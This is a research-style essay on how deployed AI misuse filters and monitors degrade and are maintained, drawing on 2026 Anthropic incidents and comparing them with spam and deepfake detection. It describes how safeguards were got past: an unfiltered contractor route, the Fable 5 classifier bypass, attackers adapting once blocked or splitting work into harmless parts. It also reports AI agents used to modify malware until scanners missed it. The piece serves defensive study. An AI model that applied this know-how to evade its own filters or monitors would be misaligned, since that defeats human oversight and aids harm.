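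Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

For the later review, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent through these platforms and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and the remaining 62 came from other sources.

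Sonnet 5, which did the review, was a classifier with an unknown miss rate, and it read only people's requests, not the models' answers. A language model that Google used to check prompts for cyber misuse missed about a fifth of newly disguised requests. If Sonnet 5 missed the same share, the true count would be about 78 transcripts instead of 62, which would barely change the finding. A much higher miss rate would change it, but contractors had less reason to disguise requests that nothing was blocking.

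None of this measures the classifiers' accuracy, since even a perfect classifier would have blocked nothing. If a filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it examines, but 2% of harmful exchanges bypass it, the overall true-positive rate is 0.98 × 95%, or about 93%. That is a small drop overall, but the rate is zero for an attacker who finds the unfiltered route. Red-teaming the filter would never have found this gap, whereas sending a few known harmful prompts through every platform each day would probably have found it at once.

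Anthropic is mainly concerned that it may have made other mistakes of this kind. thezvi (2026) agrees in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* and suggests that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak. thezvi also cites two more cases from Anthropic's report. A few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview, though Anthropic checked the logs and considers the risk low. A filter meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had also failed unnoticed for several generations of models. Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating of the biological and chemical weapons risk from "very low" to "low".

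### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, people got past a deployed filter. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way past Fable 5's classifiers. On 12 June the US government, which had learned of the report, barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

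Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the bypass led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work and had not exposed the abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic had already called the bypass "narrow" on the day of the suspension.

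Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion because its newest product was off the market. But anyone with the Amazon report and access to the older models could check the comparison. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that both versions were extremely strong. FAR.AI's automated search, published in July, found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

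Anthropic explained that the filter blocked routine work because the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. An attack then has to get through this "safety margin" before it reaches anything dangerous. The margin for Fable 5 was the widest Anthropic had used. A wide margin protects users from serious misuse, but it also increases the number of harmless answers that count as a bypass if someone obtains them. A developer that widens its margin could therefore receive more jailbreak reports while letting through less harm.

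To deal with this, Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a severity scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools already offer
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first.

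The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and public access returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the two sides as being in "a fragile truce". By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. So the company could fix a known weakness in under three weeks. But the 99% applies only to that technique, and the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so outsiders can't calculate whether Youden's J went up or down.

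Anthropic later adjusted its biology filter in the other direction, so that it blocks far fewer harmless biology requests than the version Fable 5 launched with. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company consulted experts, revised the filter's constitution and retrained the classifier. This change and the previous one make it harder to compare the filters with their earlier versions.

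### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic also looks for misuse after the model has answered. Since June 2026 it has used self-assessment, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026). After each answer, the system adds a short instruction that tells Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. Users don't see the instruction or Claude's assessment.

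Self-assessment uses little compute because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation itself. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), self-assessment adds less than 2% to the compute needed to run the model.

Anthropic trained Claude to do this in two stages. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the company's safety rules to example conversations, and Claude learned to reproduce only its assessments, so that it would not learn to imitate the harmful parts of the conversations. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for correct formatting, spotting and classifying violations, recording refusals correctly, and giving priority scores close to the stronger model's.

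On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labeled high-priority, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because these figures measure agreement with another classifier, they may differ from the true-positive rates. If the stronger classifier detected only 80% of all harmful conversations and self-assessment missed all the rest, the true-positive rate would be about 62%. It would be higher if self-assessment flagged some that the stronger classifier missed.

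The method worked better on larger models. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again at a 1% false-positive rate. Claude also caught at least 80% of fraud when Anthropic had removed all fraud examples from the training data. Both results count against the prediction that filters must fall behind as models improve. Ball and colleagues' argument about weak filters also doesn't apply in its usual form, because the assessor here is as capable as the model. But a jailbreak that misleads the model may also mislead its assessment, so the two layers are unlikely to fail independently.

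Self-assessment was much less effective at blocking attacks as they happened. It cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网, because a blocked attacker knows at once which request triggered the block and can try another. Anthropic therefore runs it silently in the background. Every night, the system groups the flags by customer and sends accounts with several serious flags to investigators.

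Harmful conversations are so rare that a 1% false-positive rate would overwhelm investigators with false flags, but grouping flags by account makes that rate tolerable. If investigators looked only at accounts with at least five flags in a day, an innocent customer with 50 conversations a day would reach that threshold by chance about once in 7,000 days, while a customer with 50 harmful conversations would average 39 flags. Detectors of AI-written text gain the same advantage from having many samples from one source. The advantage is smaller in practice because false flags cluster. For example, a security researcher whose ordinary work looks suspicious may get five flags every day. Grouping also doesn't help catch someone who needs only one answer.

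Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. One customer using Claude through Anthropic's API had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the method led investigators to a group that was using Claude to automate scams in which fraudsters gain a victim's trust before taking their money.

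Before self-assessment, Anthropic's count of misuse did not include those 100,000 violations, so a catch rate based on that count would have been too high. A spam filter's catch rate would be too high for the same reason if it were based on user reports.

### Misuse found between December 2025 and August 2026

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse that went far enough to need investigators. It covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors.

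One group, whose activity Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and modify the malware until it was no longer detected. Anthropic warns that capable attackers may in theory now get around a new detection method faster than defenders can introduce the next one. The group was evading malware scanners, not output filters, but this is a real case of the automated adaptation that researchers have mostly simulated.

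In another case, criminals stole a customer's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. An attacker loses little when a provider closes an account that belongs to someone else. Email filters that rely on sender reputation have the same weakness.

The biological cases were harder to judge. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support weapons development. Anthropic could not determine whether their research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). If investigators who can read whole conversations can't tell whether research is legitimate, there is no correct label to score a filter against.

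A specialist team identified these operations because blocking individual answers had not stopped them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists its safety goals, says that stopping sophisticated misuse can require investigating patterns across many users. The company aims to automate such investigations by January 2027, starting with cyberattacks.

All the misuse involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except one distillation case on a Fable or Mythos model. Anthropic notes that the newer models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Those safeguards may well be part of the explanation, but limited access may be too. Fable 5 was available for only about 65 of the 274 days the report covers, and Mythos 5 went only to selected organizations. Investigations take time, so some misuse from July and August may not have come to light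 yet. Criminals may also have preferred the older models because they were less protected, in which case the stronger filter moved some misuse to those models instead of preventing it.

### Why these records don't show a trend

Anthropic describes the cases in its threat report as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. Even a complete list of detected cases wouldn't show whether Anthropic's filters were getting better or worse. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways detected cases could double in a year.

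| | Actual cases | Share detected | Detected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year, more misuse | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| Second year, better detection | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Second year, much more misuse and worse detection | 4,000 | 10% | 400 |

Anthropic's Transparency Hub has the same limitation. It gives half-yearly totals, including 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC from January to June 2026, but a count of reports doesn't show how much abuse went undetected.

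A developer with two detection methods could roughly estimate its filter's true-positive rate. Suppose an output filter flags 60 abusive accounts, self-assessment flags 50, and 30 accounts are on both lists. The filter caught 30 of the 50 accounts that self-assessment found, so if the methods work independently, its true-positive rate is about 60% and there are about 100 abusive accounts in all. In practice, both methods probably catch the most blatant cases, which would make the 60% estimate too high. Repeating the calculation every few months would still be useful, because a falling overlap would be an early sign of decay.

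Any such series would also have to cover the whole process, including what happens after a flag. Anthropic's Risk Report gives figures for a related system, which monitors Claude's behaviour when the company's own staff use it. Before people see the results, a second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi points out that in two cases it also discards most of the true positives. Staff then review about 50 cases a week. Someone who knew only the first stage's true-positive rate would greatly overestimate how much misbehaviour reaches a human reviewer.

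No developer seems to regularly publish true-positive rates for a deployed filter. Outsiders can't easily measure them either. Anyone can run an old version of SpamAssassin on new spam, but the large developers don't release old versions of their production filters or the harmful exchanges that got past them.

Anthropic has at least some of the necessary data. It says in its roadmap that it built an automated red-teaming system and ran it against three generations of its production biology classifiers, using the same eight questions each time. The system matched or beat the best human entry in Anthropic's bug bounties in all 24 combinations of question and classifier, and took one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months. Comparing the system's results across the three generations would show whether each classifier was harder to beat than the last. So far, Anthropic has published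 only the comparison between the system and the human entries, though it plans to release more detail. Anthropic promises in the roadmap to keep the protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but adds that "we cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

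## Which lessons carry over to output filters

Outsiders can't yet measure how a deployed output filter's performance changes over time, so the longer records of spam filters and deepfake detectors are still the best guide, to the extent that the three problems are alike. The table compares the three problems on seven points that affect how long a classifier stays useful.

| | Deepfake detector | Spam filter | Output filter |
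|---|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Whether a model made or altered an item | Whether the recipient would want a message | Whether an answer would help someone do harm |
| Who controls the generator | Other companies, or nobody | The spammer | Usually the filter's own developer |
| Whether the defender sees every attempt | No, only what people post or submit | Yes, for mail to its own users | Yes, for requests to its own service |
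| How quickly errors get labels | Late or never | Soon, from user reports | False alarms soon, misses late or never |
| What evasion costs | Often only the effort of trying another generator | Little for new wording, more for new domains and computers | From tens of dollars to many thousands, plus lost accounts |
| How fast a fix reaches everyone | As each operator updates | At once with a large provider, slowly with installed software | At once on a hosted service, never for released weights |
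| Harm from one miss | From none to a large fraud | Usually a few seconds of someone's time | Usually little, but possibly many deaths |

### What the filter looks for, and in whose output

The most pessimistic results about deepfakes don't carry over to output filters. They concern detecting an item's origin, which a better generator can hide, whereas an output filter looks for harmful content, which has to be in the answer for the answer to be useful. Spam filtering is a closer comparison, since an advertisement for pills has to mention pills somehow. But spammers write for strangers who won't make any effort to decode a message, while someone who asks a model for forbidden help will gladly decode the reply. An output filter's task is therefore harder than a spam filter's, because the content can be much more heavily disguised.

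The biggest advantage of output filtering is that the developer also controls the generator. The developer can run the filter on a new model's answers before release, train the model to refuse, read the model's activations, or delay the release. Email providers never had such control over spammers' software. A developer loses this advantage once it publishes the model's weights.

### Seeing attempts and learning from them

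A deepfake's maker can test it privately against several detectors and post it only when it passes. Someone attacking a hosted language model has to send each attempt to the developer's servers, where even the failures leave a record. That record helps only if the developer looks at it, and Anthropic failed to look at its contractors' traffic for eleven months. Attackers can also practise on guard models that anyone can download, though what works on those may not work on the hosted model's filters.

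Output filters compare worst with spam filters in their supply of labeled examples, because people rarely report a harmful answer that they asked for. Privacy commitments can make this worse. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a monitoring system for business customers in which Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations and Anthropic does not use them to train classifiers. A customer's security team might confirm that an answer was harmful without the filter learning from it.

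### What evasion costs and what it gains

A spammer has to recover the cost of evasion from sales, so even a small increase can make a campaign unprofitable. FAR.AI found that the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold, which suggests that the price depends mostly on the developer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some successful attacks used components a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. A price of $14,000 would deter most petty fraudsters, but not a state or a well-funded group that wants one particular answer. Attackers can also share a bypass, so others may pay nothing to use it.

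Fixes to output filters reach users much faster than fixes to early spam filters did. Administrators had to install each new release of SpamAssassin, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can protect every user with one update.

The harm from a miss depends on the kind of misuse. A group that uses a chatbot to run scams needs thousands of answers, much as a spammer needs thousands of deliveries, so a filter that blocks most of them prevents most of the harm. The lessons from spam therefore apply well to scams but poorly to biological weapons, where one missed answer may be enough for an attack.

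### Arguments for and against the analogy

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of research on attacks against machine learning, uses spam to show how an arms race develops. Spammers disguised their wording to get past text filters, and some put the text inside images. Image spam later declined, but spammers kept inventing new tricks.

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) applies this reasoning to language models, comparing jailbreaks to zero-day exploits, which are attacks the defender has never seen. It argues that defenders can't stay ahead if new attacks take far fewer resources than new defences. In January 2025, it judged that attacks on language models were much easier to build than effective defences, and noted that one language model could generate attacks on another. *Rapid Response* (2024) adds that people had broken many defences within hours of their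 release, and compares this with a decade of limited progress in protecting image classifiers.

This is a serious argument, and it is consistent with AISI finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But much of the evidence comes from defences that attackers could study in full. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* itself cites security researcher Nicholas Carlini's suggestion that work on image classifiers may have made the problem too hard by giving attackers complete access to the model. (Carlini thought language models might be even harder to secure.) People who attack a hosted filter can't inspect its parameters, and they risk losing their accounts.

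*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested known jailbreaks against filters instead of against models alone, and nearly every jailbreak was caught by at least one filter. That is encouraging, but it overstates the protection from any single filter, because an operator doesn't know in advance which one will catch a given attack. Running several filters at once would flag more harmless traffic. Five filters that each wrongly flag 1% of it, independently of one another, would together flag 4.9%.

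FAR.AI argues most forcefully against fatalism. It attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment, and concludes that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". Its results support this for known attacks, but they can't show whether developers will keep up with new ones.

Biggio and Roli also distinguish reactive security, in which each side learns from the other's last move, from proactive security, in which the designer anticipates attacks. Spam filtering was mostly reactive. AI developers can be more proactive by using their own strongest models to attack a filter before anyone else sees it, as OpenAI did when it used 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks. If automation makes attacks easier, developers can also use it to rehearse them. They still have to find a fix that doesn't block too much legitimate use, which is harder to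 automate.

Like spam filters, output filters will need constant maintenance, which will probably keep restoring much of the effectiveness they lose. But the comparison with spam is a poor guide to whether the remaining misses will be tolerable.

### The arithmetic of upkeep

Suppose that a filter's Youden's J halves every year without retraining, roughly as it did for one image detector on X, and that each retraining restores it completely. These rates are illustrative, since no developer has published a decay rate for an output filter. After *t* years without retraining, J is 2^(−*t*) times its starting value. If the developer retrains every *T* years, the average over each cycle, as a share of the starting value, is

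(1 − 2^(−*T*)) / (*T* ln 2).

| Retraining schedule | Average J, as a share of its starting value | J just before retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Every two years | 54% | 25% |
| Yearly | 72% | 50% |
| Quarterly | 92% | 84% |
| Monthly | 97% | 94% |

Retraining quarterly instead of yearly adds 20 percentage points. Retraining monthly adds only about 5 more and takes three times as much work as quarterly retraining. If the decline were slower, with a half-life of three and a half years, yearly retraining would be enough to keep the average at 91%.

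A filter can therefore remain useful despite a short half-life. This conclusion depends most on the assumption that retraining restores J completely. If the best achievable J fell by 5% a year, even continuous retraining would maintain only 60% of the original value after ten years. The strong form of the pessimistic prediction requires this kind of lasting loss. In experiments, deepfake detectors mostly recovered well when enough new examples were available, and much less when they were scarce.

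### When one success is enough

Averages are misleading when a single successful attack could be disastrous. As another illustration, suppose that attackers find a new bypass every 30 days and the developer takes 10 days to discover and fix each one. Then for a third of the time, anyone who knows the current bypass can get past the filter. If bypasses appeared at random instead of at regular intervals, some would overlap, and the share would be 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28%.

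This would barely change the filter's average accuracy. If the filter normally catches 90% of harmful requests but none from people using an open bypass, and those people send 1% of harmful requests, its true-positive rate would drop to 89.1% while the bypass was open. With the bypass open for ten days each month, the monthly average would be 89.7%. A dashboard showing only that average would look fine, although the most determined attackers could get through on those ten days.

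Faster fixes help a great deal against most misuse. Cutting the delay from 10 days to 2 would reduce the open time from 33% to about 7%. This supports the argument in *Rapid Response* for investing in monitoring and quick adaptation instead of trying to build a defence that never fails. But *Rapid Response* also warns that attackers who learn how the response system works may design attacks around it.

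But a patient attacker with access to each new bypass would still get an opening every month. With a 10-day delay, the attacker would wait at most 20 days for the next one, and with a 2-day delay, at most 28. To make the wait much longer, the developer has to make bypasses rarer. A short delay helps if the attacker needs answers over many months, because the opening might close before the work is done. It helps less if the attacker can collect everything in an afternoon with a script.

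Ten days may also be optimistic. In June, 18 days passed between the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the government's decision to lift its restrictions. The model was offline throughout, so nobody could use the reported bypass, but on a service that stayed online, an 18-day delay every month would leave the filter vulnerable 60% of the time. The vulnerable period also begins when an attacker finds the bypass, so someone who keeps it secret from the developer could use it for much longer.

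### Other providers and open-weight models

Even a perfect filter blocks harmful outputs only from the model it is applied to. FAR.AI expects an attacker who is refused by one model to try several others, until they give up, settle for something less severe, attract the attention of investigators or find a model that complies. The public's protection therefore depends heavily on whichever capable models within reach have the weakest safeguards. Email is different, because a spammer who wants to reach Gmail's users has to get past Gmail's filter.

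Open-weight models offer the easiest alternative, and they are not far behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each open-weight model with the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as high on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

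The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the most capable existing models could be longer.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier are somewhat longer for cyberattack skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on short security tasks and on simulated networks in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, was about four months behind on the tasks and nearly seven on the networks. In AISI's tests through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index and reached a similar figure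 for a later model, GLM-5.3.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Safeguards hardly slowed AISI's testers. British and American government testers also found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

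These lags change how long a filter has to last, because a filter on an older proprietary model prevents much less harm once an open-weight model can give the same help. With the illustrative half-life of one year, a filter that nobody retrained would still have 84% of its original J after 93 days and 67% after seven months. Gradual decay matters little over such a short period, but at one new bypass a month, attackers would find about three in 93 days. The filter gives defenders time, which AISI says they can use to prepare before the same capabilities become available without safeguards. The developer then has to filter its next model too.

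A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still limit what the model learns. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning environments, while trying to keep the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

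Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test, which asks models to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. They also kept the model below DeepSeek's, when it would otherwise have led the open models listed. But they prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the rest probably comes from general coding skill, which Moonshot could hardly remove without spoiling the product. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in.

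This protection works wherever the model runs, unlike a filter, but Moonshot can't strengthen it in copies people have already downloaded. AISI lists monitoring, classifiers and user bans among the measures that need control over access. A developer also can't withdraw published weights.

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders benefit from them too. Moonshot says open weights let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI considers this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a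 week as a ransomware gang can. The two disagree mainly about how fast defenders can adopt the tools, not about whether filters can restrain open models.

### Accounts as the counterpart of sender reputation

AI developers can judge accounts by reputation, much as email providers judge senders. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* describes enforcement that ranges from modifying prompts to blocking accounts.

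Bans are most useful against attackers who need many attempts. By Gray Swan's figures, an attacker would need about 24 independent attempts for an even chance of getting help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra. If the developer closed each account after three failures, each account would have about an 8% chance of success, and the attacker would need eight accounts for an even chance. Identity checks make bans more effective, because eight accounts are easy to get if each requires only an email address but much harder if each requires proof of a different identity.

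Identity checks can also decide who gets a less restricted model, as when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Identity checks for the general public were less developed, so Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, not just for foreign nationals.

Monitoring across many requests can catch people who split a harmful project into harmless-looking parts. In one operation against roughly 50 organizations, described in Anthropic's September threat report, an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) argues that a developer can't detect the most sophisticated misuse if it analyzes each interaction separately and then discards it. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days when it released Fable 5.

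An example shows why the period over which investigators count flags matters. Suppose an attacker sends two harmful requests a day, a monitor flags 30% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and investigators look at any account with five flags. If they count each day's flags separately, the attacker never reaches five. Over 30 days, the attacker would collect 18 flags on average, while an innocent customer with the same number of requests would collect 0.6.

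Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let an AI company keep their data. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for such customers in September 2026, and a public beta followed in November. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud provider look for patterns across them. When these systems detect a possible threat, they create a case file that contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security team investigates.

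This arrangement suits cases of stolen credentials, since the customer is a victim and wants to be warned. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, so only a change in behaviour over time reveals the theft. The arrangement would work less well if the people receiving the warning were responsible for the misuse.

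Stolen accounts remain a weak point of this approach, because a thief gets the trust the customer earned, including through any identity checks.
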